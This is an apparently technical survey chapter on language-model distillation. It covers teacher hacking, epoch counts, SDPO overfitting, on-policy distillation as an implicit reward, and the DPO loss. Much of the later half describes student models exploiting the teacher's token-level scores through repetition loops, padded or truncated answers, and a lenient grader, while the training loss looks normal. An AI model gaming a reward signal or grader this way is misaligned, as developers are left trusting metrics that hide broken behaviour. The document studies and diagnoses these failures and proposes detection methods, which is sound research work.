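Fresh answers do not correct the teacher's own faults. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' experiments trained on fresh episodes and still over-optimised. One likely reason they differed from the T5 students is that they had caught up with their teachers and were better at some decisions, so further imitation could make them worse. The T5 students were still well short of matching their teacher after 50 epochs.

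### A bend in the curve as a warning sign

A developer has no oracle, but can measure the distance between student and teacher on held-out prompts. In the fresh-answer runs, this distance D followed a power law in training time t:

D = C · t^(−a), so log D = log C − a · log t.

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −a. Suppose the distance is 16 after one epoch and 12 after three. Each tripling of training time multiplies the distance by three quarters, so extending the line gives 9 after nine epochs and 6.75 after 27. If the developer measured 8.5 at epoch 27, the curve would have bent away from the line. With fixed answers, the curve bent this way at about the time teacher hacking began, and Tiapkin and colleagues suggest using the bend to detect the hacking.

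The bend is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause. Ordinary overfitting also bends the curve, and so does a student too small to match its teacher, because its distance from the teacher levels off above zero. The researchers were able to compare their fixed-answer runs with fresh-answer runs, but a developer who has only fixed answers must guess the line from a few early measurements.

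A bend also may not show how severe the damage is. When the researchers used fewer prompts, the student ended further from the oracle, but its distance from the teacher followed almost the same path. No comparison of the student with the teacher can replace a separate check of the student's answers, as Hara and Hino's proof also implies.

### When many passes help

In the T5 experiments, the distance from the oracle stayed stable for the first one to three epochs. Tiapkin and colleagues recommend stopping there if fresh answers are unavailable. Later work on reasoning models shows that this is not a general rule.

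Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions written by stronger models. This is offline distillation that uses the teacher's text but not its token probabilities. Every run made 51,200 updates, each on one example, so a run could use 51,200 examples once, 400 examples 128 times, or something in between. The table gives average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

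| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled Olmo's accuracy, which stayed near its best even at 128 epochs. The model's loss on held-out solutions rose considerably with more epochs, which normally indicates overfitting, yet its accuracy on new problems improved. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have missed most of this improvement.

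Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo finished its answer before running out of space only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the student was mainly learning to carry a long argument through to an answer.

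The two Qwen models did get worse at high epoch counts, and the smaller one declined sooner and further. But each row is a separate run, and the runs with more repetition also had fewer examples, so the table does not show how much of the decline repetition caused. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping when the model can predict almost every token of its training solutions, because accuracy stopped improving at about that point.

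Teacher quality also mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo on solutions from either an 8-billion-parameter teacher or a 0.6-billion-parameter one. When they increased training from 6,400 to 25,600 updates, the best average accuracy rose from 26.1 to 35.5 per cent with the stronger teacher but fell from 21.6 to 20.8 per cent with the weaker one. The fall was small, but it was in the direction that Burns and colleagues' results would predict.

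*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found evidence in favour of repetition. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 reasoning examples gave better results than one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches to keep the number of updates the same, gave better results still, so variety also helped.

Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these studies. One pass over the XSum set covers 200,000 summaries, nearly four times as many examples as Kopiczko and colleagues used in an entire run. Their examples were much longer, at up to 10,000 tokens compared with 128 for a summary. A limit of three epochs may be sensible for short answers from a fixed set, but it would have ended the reasoning models' training long before they reached their best performance.

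### Fresh answers to old problems

Fresh answers protected the T5 students, but a student can write new answers to the same problems and still fail to learn anything that transfers. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the student writes several programs for each coding problem. The teacher, a copy of the same model, also sees a successful program from the same batch and any error messages.

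The researchers compared SDPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method with no teacher. GRPO makes a student's more successful attempts at a problem more likely and its less successful ones less likely. Both methods used problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of programming-competition problems, each with test cases.

Hübotter and colleagues, who introduced SDPO, had trained on every problem with half of its test cases removed and then evaluated on the complete set. Adhinarta and colleagues instead divided the problems into two equal halves and trained on only one of them. This gave them three groups for evaluation:

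- training problems, with the test cases used in training
- training problems, with test cases kept out of training
- unseen problems, with all their test cases

The table shows how scores changed over 200 updates, in percentage points and averaged over four runs.

| Model | SDPO, training problems, same tests | SDPO, training problems, new tests | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
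| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO greatly improved all three models on the problems they had practised, but none of them got better at new ones. Olmo became much worse at new problems. Qwen3-14B gained more than 20 points on practised problems, while its change on new ones was too small to call a decline.

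New test cases did not reveal this because all the tests for a problem check the same program. Suppose the problem is to find the longest run of equal digits in a number, and training uses the inputs 11233 and 55501. A held-out input such as 70007 will catch a program that only lists the answers to those two inputs, but not a student that has memorised a correct program, because that program works on every input. Only a different problem can show whether the student has become better at programming.

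The ranking of the two methods depended on whether the model was tested on training problems or unseen ones. After 80 updates, about when Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 per cent on the training problems with SDPO and 43.8 per cent with GRPO. On unseen problems it scored 30.1 per cent with SDPO and 33.3 per cent with GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that SDPO overfits to its training problems. Consistent with this, they found that Qwen3-14B wrote fewer structurally different programs for each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO. But repetition may not be the only cause. Before any training, they compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the score on unseen problems. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO's update pointed partly away from that direction (a cosine similarity of −0.17, where 1 would be perfect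 agreement), while GRPO's pointed partly towards it (0.12), so the teacher's signal was unhelpful for new problems from the start. However, SDPO's direction was slightly favourable for Olmo, the model that went on to lose the most, so this test does not explain everything.

### Losses outside the training domain

A student can also improve on new problems of the kind it practises while getting worse at other tasks. In another experiment, Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and the use of software tools, and tested each model on all five. Within the training domain, SDPO raised the average from 49.6 to 66.1 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 67.0 per cent.

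Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered the average score on the other domains by between 7.1 and 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After SDPO training on physics, for instance, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9 to 12.5 per cent, although the drop varied a lot from run to run. The pattern reversed when the models were trained on tool use, with SDPO raising the other scores by 0.9 points and GRPO lowering them by 2.1.

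Several out-of-domain scores peaked early in training and then fell steadily. A developer who tested only on the training domain would have seen no reason to stop training.

Distillation from a separate, larger teacher can have a similar drawback. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train four Qwen3.5 students on questions about images, both by imitation of fresh teacher answers and by on-policy distillation. The table gives the average change for the two methods, in percentage points.

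| Student's parameters | Image benchmarks | Text and video benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | +0.9 | −2.5 |
| 2 billion | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 9 billion | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The smallest student lost the most, which supports the paper's explanation that a small model has too little capacity to imitate a much larger one without losing other abilities. GRPO on the same questions raised the two smallest students' average scores on text and on video, so training on images did not by itself cause the losses.

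Repetition made the fall in benchmark scores slightly worse. With on-policy distillation, the smallest student's average on the text benchmarks fell from 25.2 to 23.2 per cent in the first epoch and to 22.4 per cent after a second. Most of the fall came in the first epoch, though even that epoch repeated some of the harder questions. Both methods used fresh answers throughout, but this did not prevent the fall.

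### Two thousand updates on one problem

Despite these results, a student can improve when trained on a single problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, tried this with 24 different mathematics problems, one at a time, and the student improved every time.

The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the teacher was a stronger model of the same size and family. At each update, the student wrote hundreds of new attempts at the same problem, and the teacher scored their tokens. After 279 updates, the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.4 per cent to between 48.0 and 51.7 per cent, depending on which problem it trained on. Training on the full set of 17,000 problems raised the average to 53.7 per cent, compared with the teacher's 55.9 per cent.

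Hou and colleagues continued training on three of the problems for 2,000 updates, including one that asks for the smallest positive integer N for which N · 2^2024 is a multiple of 2024 (the answer is 253). Accuracy on held-out competition problems rose for about 300 updates and then stayed level, without declining in any of the three runs. In the shorter runs, students trained on one hard problem also improved outside mathematics, averaging 40.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, up from 32.4, and 24.2 per cent on GPQA, up from 19.4. The researchers measured only mathematics in the long runs, so the results don't rule out later losses elsewhere.

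Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, independently obtained similar results with the same student and teacher. After 1,000 updates, the student averaged 68.4 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks when trained on one problem, compared with 72.1 per cent when trained on the full set.

They also measured how much variety one problem provides. The teacher gives the student a signal at every position in an attempt, so each position counts as a separate situation. They sorted the situations from full training into 200 groups, according to the teacher's internal representation of the text so far. Attempts at a single problem covered 71.5 per cent of the groups within 300 updates. Training on sixteen problems from different subjects covered 98.9 per cent and matched the accuracy of full training, while training on sixteen similar problems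 did much worse. These results agree with the T5 experiments on the value of varied prompts, but they also show that one prompt can produce a lot of variety when the answers are long.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the single-problem runs and SDPO is probably whether the teacher sees a solution. SDPO's teacher is given a working program, so its token probabilities favour that program, and the student can match them by memorising it. The teacher in the single-problem runs sees only the problem. It failed all 16 attempts at most of the hard problems, yet these problems helped the student most. The teacher cannot pass on an answer it does not have, so the student must be learning something more general.

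Hou and colleagues found that this was partly a style of reasoning. The student moved closest to the teacher on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses when checking its work or trying another approach. Fu and colleagues found that a student trained on an empty prompt, or on ordinary chat messages with almost no mathematics, reached about the same accuracy in mathematics as one trained on real problems.

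Whether the teacher changes during training may also matter. Hou and colleagues suggest that their runs stayed level because the student's distance from the teacher shrinks during training, leaving less to change. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that the distance fell by 78 to 84 per cent between updates 30 and 300, whether training used one problem or 17,000. SDPO's teacher is a copy of the student and changes with it, so there may be no fixed point at which the updates die away.

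Another possible reason is that the student in the single-problem runs stayed below its teacher's level on average, unlike Zhong and colleagues' agents, and so had little advantage to lose. Having a teacher of the same size may also have helped. Lee and colleagues' smallest student had a teacher more than 30 times its size.

The single-problem runs do not seem to have needed fresh attempts to stay stable. In one test, Fu and colleagues trained the student on the same 64 attempts at one problem at every update. The student improved for about 200 updates and then stopped improving, but it did not collapse.

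None of these studies ran SDPO and single-problem distillation side by side, so the explanations remain tentative. A direct test would train on the LiveCodeBench problems with a separate, stronger teacher that never sees a solution. If scores on unseen problems then rose, the solution in the teacher's prompt would be the likely cause of SDPO's failure. If they still fell, repetition of the problems would become a more likely explanation.

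## When the student exploits the teacher's scoring

On-policy distillation gives a student fresh answers to learn from, but it also lets the student determine which text the teacher scores. If some kind of bad text scores well, training makes it more common, even if the teacher would almost never write it. In several 2026 experiments, students ended up repeating a phrase until they reached the length limit, while the training loss looked normal.

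### The teacher's probability as a reward

Reverse KL can be rewritten as a reinforcement-learning objective. For each possible next token a, let p(a) be the student's probability and q(a) the teacher's. Reverse KL is the sum of p(a) · [log p(a) − log q(a)]. Changing the sign and splitting the sum gives

−reverse KL = Σ p(a) log q(a) + H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

H(p) is the student's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Minimising reverse KL is therefore the same as maximising the average of log q(a) plus the entropy. In reinforcement-learning terms, log q(a) is the reward for writing token a, and the entropy term keeps the student from always choosing the teacher's likeliest token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, call the teacher an implicit reward model, because its probabilities do the job of a reward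 model that nobody trained. (DPO also has an implicit reward, but that one depends on the student's drift from its reference model.)

In the earlier example, the teacher assigns "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each, while the student assigns them 0.99 and 0.01. The reward for either word is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Adding the student's entropy of 0.056 gives −0.637, the negative of the reverse KL calculated earlier.

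Many implementations look only at the token the student actually wrote and calculate its advantage:

A = log q(a) − log p(a).

The advantage is ln(0.5/0.99) = −0.683 for "sofa" and ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.912 for "couch". Training raises a token's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, in proportion to the advantage. This student usually writes "sofa" and gets a small push away from it, but about once in a hundred times it writes "couch" and gets a large push towards it.

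The average advantage is 0.99 × (−0.683) + 0.01 × 3.912 = −0.637, which is again the negative of the reverse KL. Since KL divergence is never negative, the average advantage can't rise above zero. A student can approach zero by learning to match its teacher on ordinary text, or by writing text on which the two models already agree, whether or not that text is useful.

Most implementations also update each token using only that token's advantage, without counting the advantages of later tokens. Thinking Machines does this by setting the discount factor to zero, and larger discount factors did not improve its results. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting later advantages would give the correct gradient for the whole answer but make it much noisier. For an answer of T tokens, the paper's upper bound on the variance grows as T⁴ if later advantages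 count and as T² if they don't, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

On-policy distillation also resembles reinforcement learning in its results. Cui and colleagues compared students before and after successful distillation on 90 AIME problems. The trained students did much better with one attempt per problem, but their lead disappeared as the number of attempts rose to 256. After giving the untrained student more attempts and doing a manual check, the researchers found no problem that only a trained student had solved. The comparison was uneven because the trained students got no extra attempts, but distillation seems mainly to have raised the probability of answers the student could already produce, which helps when the answers it favours are correct.

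### In what sense the reward is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable" in October 2025, but only "from the teacher model's point of view". The claim holds for whole answers, because the divergence is zero only if the student's output distribution exactly matches the teacher's. But during training, the teacher scores one token at a time, given everything the student has already written. Each score depends on how likely the teacher thinks that token is to come next, so bad text can score well if it is predictable.

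The same post illustrates the difference with a question about how many ice cubes are in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to tokens that led the student to the wrong answer. But it did not penalise the final answer itself, because that was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

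Repetition is a more serious case, because the predictable text can go on indefinitely. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) added increasing numbers of repetitions to a student's text and found that the teacher's predictions of what came next became more confident and the divergence between the models fell. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. The paper calls this student-induced teacher hacking.

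Matching the teacher can make a repetition loop harder for the student to leave. Suppose a phrase has already repeated several times, and the student would repeat it again with probability 0.90 and the teacher with probability 0.98. The advantage of another repetition is ln(0.98/0.90), or about +0.09, so training encourages it. The student would repeat the phrase 9 more times on average at 0.90, and 49 more times at 0.98. The teacher has the same weakness, but its own answers don't show it because it rarely starts repeating itself.

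The students in Thinking Machines' experiments had little chance to exploit the teacher's scoring. In the main mathematics experiment, the student had first trained on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by a model similar to the teacher. In another, the teacher was a copy of the student improved by reinforcement learning. Later experiments, in which the student and teacher were less similar, are a harder test of the claim.

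### A healthy run and a collapsed run

Cui and colleagues compared two runs of 100 rounds each, with 256 student answers per round. In the healthy run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model that served as the student. In the collapsed run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model that had learned to predict text but had no further training in answering questions. The table gives results on the AIME problems.

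| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy run: teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Healthy run: student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Healthy run: student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
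| Collapsed run: student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss converged smoothly in both runs, so the loss curves did not show which student had collapsed. Accuracy was also misleading, because it rose from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent in the collapsed run. A developer who checked only these two measures would have recorded a modest success. The collapse was visible in the length of the student's answers, almost all of which ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens.

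Only 0.6 per cent of the answers finished, so most of the correct ones must have been unfinished. The marking software searched the text for a number and did not require the answer to end properly. A student could therefore get credit for a correct result even if it kept writing until it reached the length limit. Whether the student improved depends on its purpose, since it solved a few more competition problems but was unusable as a chat assistant.

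A small calculation shows how the loss can miss such a large change in behaviour. The student hit the limit 99.4 per cent of the time and the teacher 2.1 per cent. The reverse KL between whole answers can't be smaller than the reverse KL between these two rates:

0.994 × ln(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 × ln(0.006/0.979) = 3.83 − 0.03 = 3.80.

A divergence of 3.80 spread over 8,160 tokens averages less than 0.0005 per token, compared with 0.637 for the single choice between "sofa" and "couch". The 3.80 is a minimum, and the true divergence was probably larger. Even so, a student can behave quite unlike its teacher while the average loss per token is almost zero.

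The problem was visible before distillation began. Cui and colleagues took the untrained students' answers, ranked them by average advantage and split them into ten equal groups. In the healthy run, the groups with higher advantages had more correct answers, and their answers were closer in length to the teacher's. In the run that later collapsed, the top group had almost no correct answers and much more truncation and repetition. One answer in that group, to a question about a walk to a coffee shop, repeated "T 10" more than 2,000 times.

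To find out whether training had followed these scores, the researchers calculated what they call the selection gap. They took the tenth of the untrained student's answers with the highest advantages and the tenth with the lowest, and measured how much each group's log-probability fell during training. The gap is the lowest group's fall minus the highest group's, so a positive value means that training favoured the answers the teacher scored well.

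The gap reached 0.07 in the healthy run and about 26 in the collapsed one. If the logarithms are natural, likelihood changed by 7 per cent in the first case and by a factor of roughly 200 billion in the second. The collapsed student had therefore followed the teacher's scores very closely, so a simple failure to learn from them cannot explain the collapse.

### Why the collapse can be sudden

Cui and colleagues' collapsed run ended with higher accuracy than it started with, so their figures do not show a rise and fall. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found a rise and fall in all three student–teacher pairs they tried in *Demystifying OPD*. The students were mathematics models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were reasoning models with 7 billion.

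At first, accuracy on held-out problems improved and repetition was close to zero. Then, within about 30 updates, nearly all the training answers began to hit the length limit, between 30 and 60 per cent of them ended in repetition, and held-out accuracy fell sharply. Zhong and colleagues' agents lost successful choices much more gradually. A developer who saved checkpoints only every 50 updates could find a healthy model at one checkpoint and a collapsed one at the next.

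Luo and colleagues attribute the speed of the collapse to a feedback loop. The effect of repeated tokens on an update depends on how common they are and how large their advantages are. Repeated tokens had larger advantages than other tokens from the start, but they were too rare to have much effect. As repetition spread, it accounted for a larger share of each update, which produced more repetition. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30 per cent of the text, with an average advantage four to nine times that of other tokens.

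The researchers detected repetition with file compression, counting an answer as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed to less than a tenth of their original size. This check takes little enough compute to run on every batch, and it doesn't require a judge or a reference answer.

### Padding answers and stopping early

A student can exploit a teacher's scores by changing the length of its answer, and repetition is one way to do this. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two length failures, which they call endless exploration and abrupt degeneration. Both depend on averaging advantages over the tokens of an answer.

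In endless exploration, the student pads a bad answer. Suppose 500 tokens of faulty reasoning have advantages that add up to −100, an average of −0.2 per token. If the student adds 7,500 tokens of filler with advantages near zero, the average becomes −100/8,000, or −0.0125. The same faulty reasoning now has one-sixteenth of its original influence on the average, so training does less to correct it. This failure depends on dividing by length, because a plain sum would still be −100.

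In abrupt degeneration, the student stops before the difficult part. It might write a 20-token opening, such as a restatement of the problem, with an average advantage of +0.05. Continuing with 480 tokens of reasoning at −0.20 would lower the average for the whole answer to −0.19, so the student scores higher by stopping after the opening, even though it has not answered the question.

Wang and colleagues observed both failures in real runs. A tuned 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher wrote longer and longer answers, while a base student of the same size with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher came to write only very short, safe ones. In both runs the average advantage rose as accuracy fell. A developer would have spotted either failure by checking answer length for sharp rises and sharp drops. A judge's scores are less reliable here because some judges favour long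 answers.

The researchers tried two ways to limit the influence of extreme advantages. Clipping limits every advantage to a fixed range. Logarithmic compression replaces an advantage A with log(1 + |A|) and keeps its sign, so that −8 becomes about −2.2 while −0.1 hardly changes. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the base student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.1 per cent to 28.6 with clipping and 30.4 with compression. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 26.7 per cent to 28.1 with clipping and 26.8 with compression. The gains are small, and the better method depends on the teacher.

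Clipping made a larger difference in diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of an answer over several steps and in any order. In *Learning from the Self-future*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation on such a model, with a teacher that could see part of the student's finished answer. The model scored 76.0 per cent on school mathematics problems before training. Without clipping, its score peaked at 77.0 per cent, began to collapse around update 150 and had fallen to 69.4 per cent by update 500. With clipping, it peaked at 81.0 per cent, though training still collapsed after the peak in some settings. The researchers suspect that reverse KL had narrowed the model's answers too far, but they did not test this.

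### Why scores become unreliable on student text

A teacher's probabilities are most informative on text like its own. Fu, Huang and colleagues studied what happens on other text, using a 7-billion-parameter student and a teacher that was a reasoning model of the same size and family. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities became more extreme later in long answers, where the student had more time to drift from what the teacher would write.

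In one long training example, the student reached a valid answer but then kept checking it, repeated the word "wait" and drifted into malformed text in another language. The teacher still gave many of these tokens high probabilities. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the teacher also tended to write long chains of reasoning.

Some low scores had a purely technical cause. Two models may split the same characters into tokens differently, so the student may write a marker in different pieces from those the teacher would use. The teacher then gives the student's first piece a low probability, although the resulting text is identical. Ignoring such markers raised the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7 per cent. A developer should rule out this mismatch before attributing low scores to the teacher's judgement.

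The paper's main remedy is to compare the two models on the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, instead of only the token the student wrote. This raised the average to 41.7 per cent without any special treatment of markers. In a related test on the 2024 AIME problems, however, the wider comparison alone lowered accuracy from 20.4 to 17.7 per cent. It raised accuracy to 23.6 per cent only when the researchers also stopped the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, which makes its text less unusual. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that matching a teacher is still an imperfect proxy for success at the task.

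A stronger teacher does not necessarily give better scores. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 65.4 per cent on the benchmarks and the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.2 per cent. Yet the base student scored slightly higher after learning from the weaker teacher (28.1 against 26.7 per cent). When the student was a tuned model, the stronger teacher was usually better.

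To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured informativeness, which is the average advantage per token on the student's correct answers minus the average on its incorrect ones. If correct answers average −0.10 and incorrect ones −0.25, informativeness is +0.15, meaning the teacher scores correct answers higher on average. For the base student and the stronger teacher, informativeness was negative, so the scores favoured incorrect answers. A developer who has problems with checkable answers can measure this before training. A single early measurement is not conclusive, though, because the weaker teacher's informativeness also started below zero and later became positive.

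### Masking and warm-up

If a collapse comes from reinforcing bad student text, removing that text should prevent it. Cui and colleagues tested this in two ways on their collapsed run, keeping the same teacher and prompts.

Masking sets the loss to zero for any answer that reaches the length limit, so the student is neither rewarded nor penalised for writing it. The masked run began much like the original one, then recovered as bad answers began to accumulate. Its final average on four mathematics competitions was 13.24 per cent, compared with 10.16 per cent without masking, even though the researchers estimated that only about 10 per cent of answers still contributed to training.

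The gain was 2.58 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but 0.51 with an 8-billion-parameter one, which is too small to mean much. Masking by length also misses loops that end before the limit. For example, one of the untrained student's highest-scoring answers repeated a meaningless fragment more than 2,000 times and then stopped at 6,465 tokens.

Warm-up means training the student on good written solutions before on-policy distillation begins. In this experiment, the warmed-up student rarely produced the long, repetitive answers that the teacher scored highly, and it never collapsed. It finished with the best average, 16.38 per cent. But it also started at a higher level than the base model, so not all of its lead over the masked run came from avoiding the collapse.

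These two results are the best evidence that student text is part of the cause. All three runs used the same teacher, but the outcome changed depending on which answers the teacher could reinforce.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues mixed complete, high-quality solutions into every training batch and added a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Together these measures prevented the collapse and improved average accuracy by 7.2 per cent. The solutions work like a continuing warm-up, because part of each update comes from text that ends properly.

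### Training only on difficult problems

Even without loops or padding, a teacher may score a student's text badly if the reasoning has already gone wrong. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by training a capable 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often failed. From 8,000 candidates, they kept 1,034 that the student solved at most 75 per cent of the time, and trained it on 904 of them.

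Accuracy fell in all eight configurations the researchers counted, while the KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that all eight would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. The same training software raised another student's accuracy from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent when that student trained on an ordinary set of school mathematics problems.

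Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher continues the student's errors instead of correcting them. If a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 10, the most predictable next number is 64. A teacher that gives 64 a high probability is predicting the text correctly but encouraging a wrong result. It could have helped only when the student wrote 54.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than the probability of 0.0078 implies. The main tests used the same 30 competition problems, so one problem was worth 3.3 points and the eight results were not independent. In three repeats of one configuration, accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. Two of the trained students were also tested on the following year's competition, and each scored 3.3 points higher than the untrained student. Two of the eight configurations did not use on-policy distillation. One used reinforcement learning with no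 teacher, and the other trained directly on reference solutions.

The configuration with reference solutions lost 11.7 points in its single run, even though it did not rely on a teacher continuing wrong reasoning. This suggests that something else about the difficult problems or the training set-up also did harm. The successful comparison does not isolate the cause, because it changed the student, the teacher and the test difficulty as well as the training problems.

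Hou and colleagues' single-problem runs are also hard to reconcile with a general rule against training on difficult problems. The hardest problems helped their students most, even though most of the training text must have contained mistakes. The teacher was closely related to the students and could easily have generated the same flawed reasoning, so its scores on that reasoning may have remained useful.

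## Why preference distillation has no natural stopping point

A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities has a definite target, because the KL divergence is zero once the two models agree. Preference distillation usually has no such target. With DPO, the loss keeps falling as long as training raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

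### From candidate answers to ranked pairs

A developer collects several candidate answers to each prompt in a set. The candidates often come from models of different families and sizes, as in *RM-Distiller* (2026), so that they vary in style and quality. A teacher model ranks or scores them, and the developer pairs preferred answers with rejected ones and trains the student on the pairs. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chat model Zephyr, for example, learned from answers that GPT-4 had ranked.

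Another common arrangement is to skip the ranking and always prefer the teacher's answer. In the coding experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the student first imitated GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. It then trained with DPO on 24,248 other problems, each with a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests and another model's solution that failed at least one. Failures from much smaller models were more useful. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 59.7 per cent when the rejected solutions came from a model of its own size, and 63.3 per cent when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

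A preference pair records only which answer won, so scores of 9 and 2 produce the same training pair as scores of 8 and 7. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, the two answers have equal scores in about 17 per cent of pairs (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*). A developer who keeps such a pair has to choose a winner arbitrarily.

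Small students may also gain less from ranked pairs. In Gao, Wan and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rating on MT-Bench, a conversation test, by 0.34 points. It raised a 1.8-billion-parameter model's rating by 0.07 and lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's by 0.02. The two smaller models gained more (0.60 and 0.21 points) from a method that scores each token by how much DPO had changed a larger teacher's probability for it, much like the method Feng and colleagues used for mathematics.

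### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from an objective that rewards good answers but limits how far the student can drift. For a given prompt, let

- y be an answer and r(y) its reward, a number that measures how good it is;
- π(y) be the probability that the student gives this answer;
- π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability for the same answer;
- β be a positive number that sets the cost of drifting from the reference model.

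The objective is to maximise

(average of r(y) over the student's answers) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the best student, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The student does not affect Z, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. This optimal student is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and a smaller β allows a larger shift.

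The equation for r(y) expresses the reward in terms of two models' probabilities, but nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, removes this difficulty. It assumes that the preferred answer w beats the rejected answer l with probability

σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Both rewards contain the same β log Z, which cancels in the subtraction. Putting the student π in place of π* leaves the margin

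m = β · { log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log [π(l)/π_ref(l)] }

and the loss

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Each of the two terms in the margin, multiplied by β, is the answer's implicit reward.

### The loss measures only the margin

The student can increase the margin by making the preferred answer more likely, or by making both answers less likely as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. The table uses β = 0.1 and shows changes in log-probability since the start of training, measured in nats (natural-log units).

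| Change for the preferred answer | Change for the rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 |
| −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 |
| −10 | −50 | 4 | 0.018 |

In the third row, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely, yet the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, just as it does in the second row. Reducing the loss to 0.018 takes another 20 nats of separation.

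A factor of 22,000 is a small change per token if the answer is long. Spread over 200 tokens, a fall of 10 nats makes each token about 5 per cent less likely. The loss is the same whether the student still writes something very similar or has moved to something worse.

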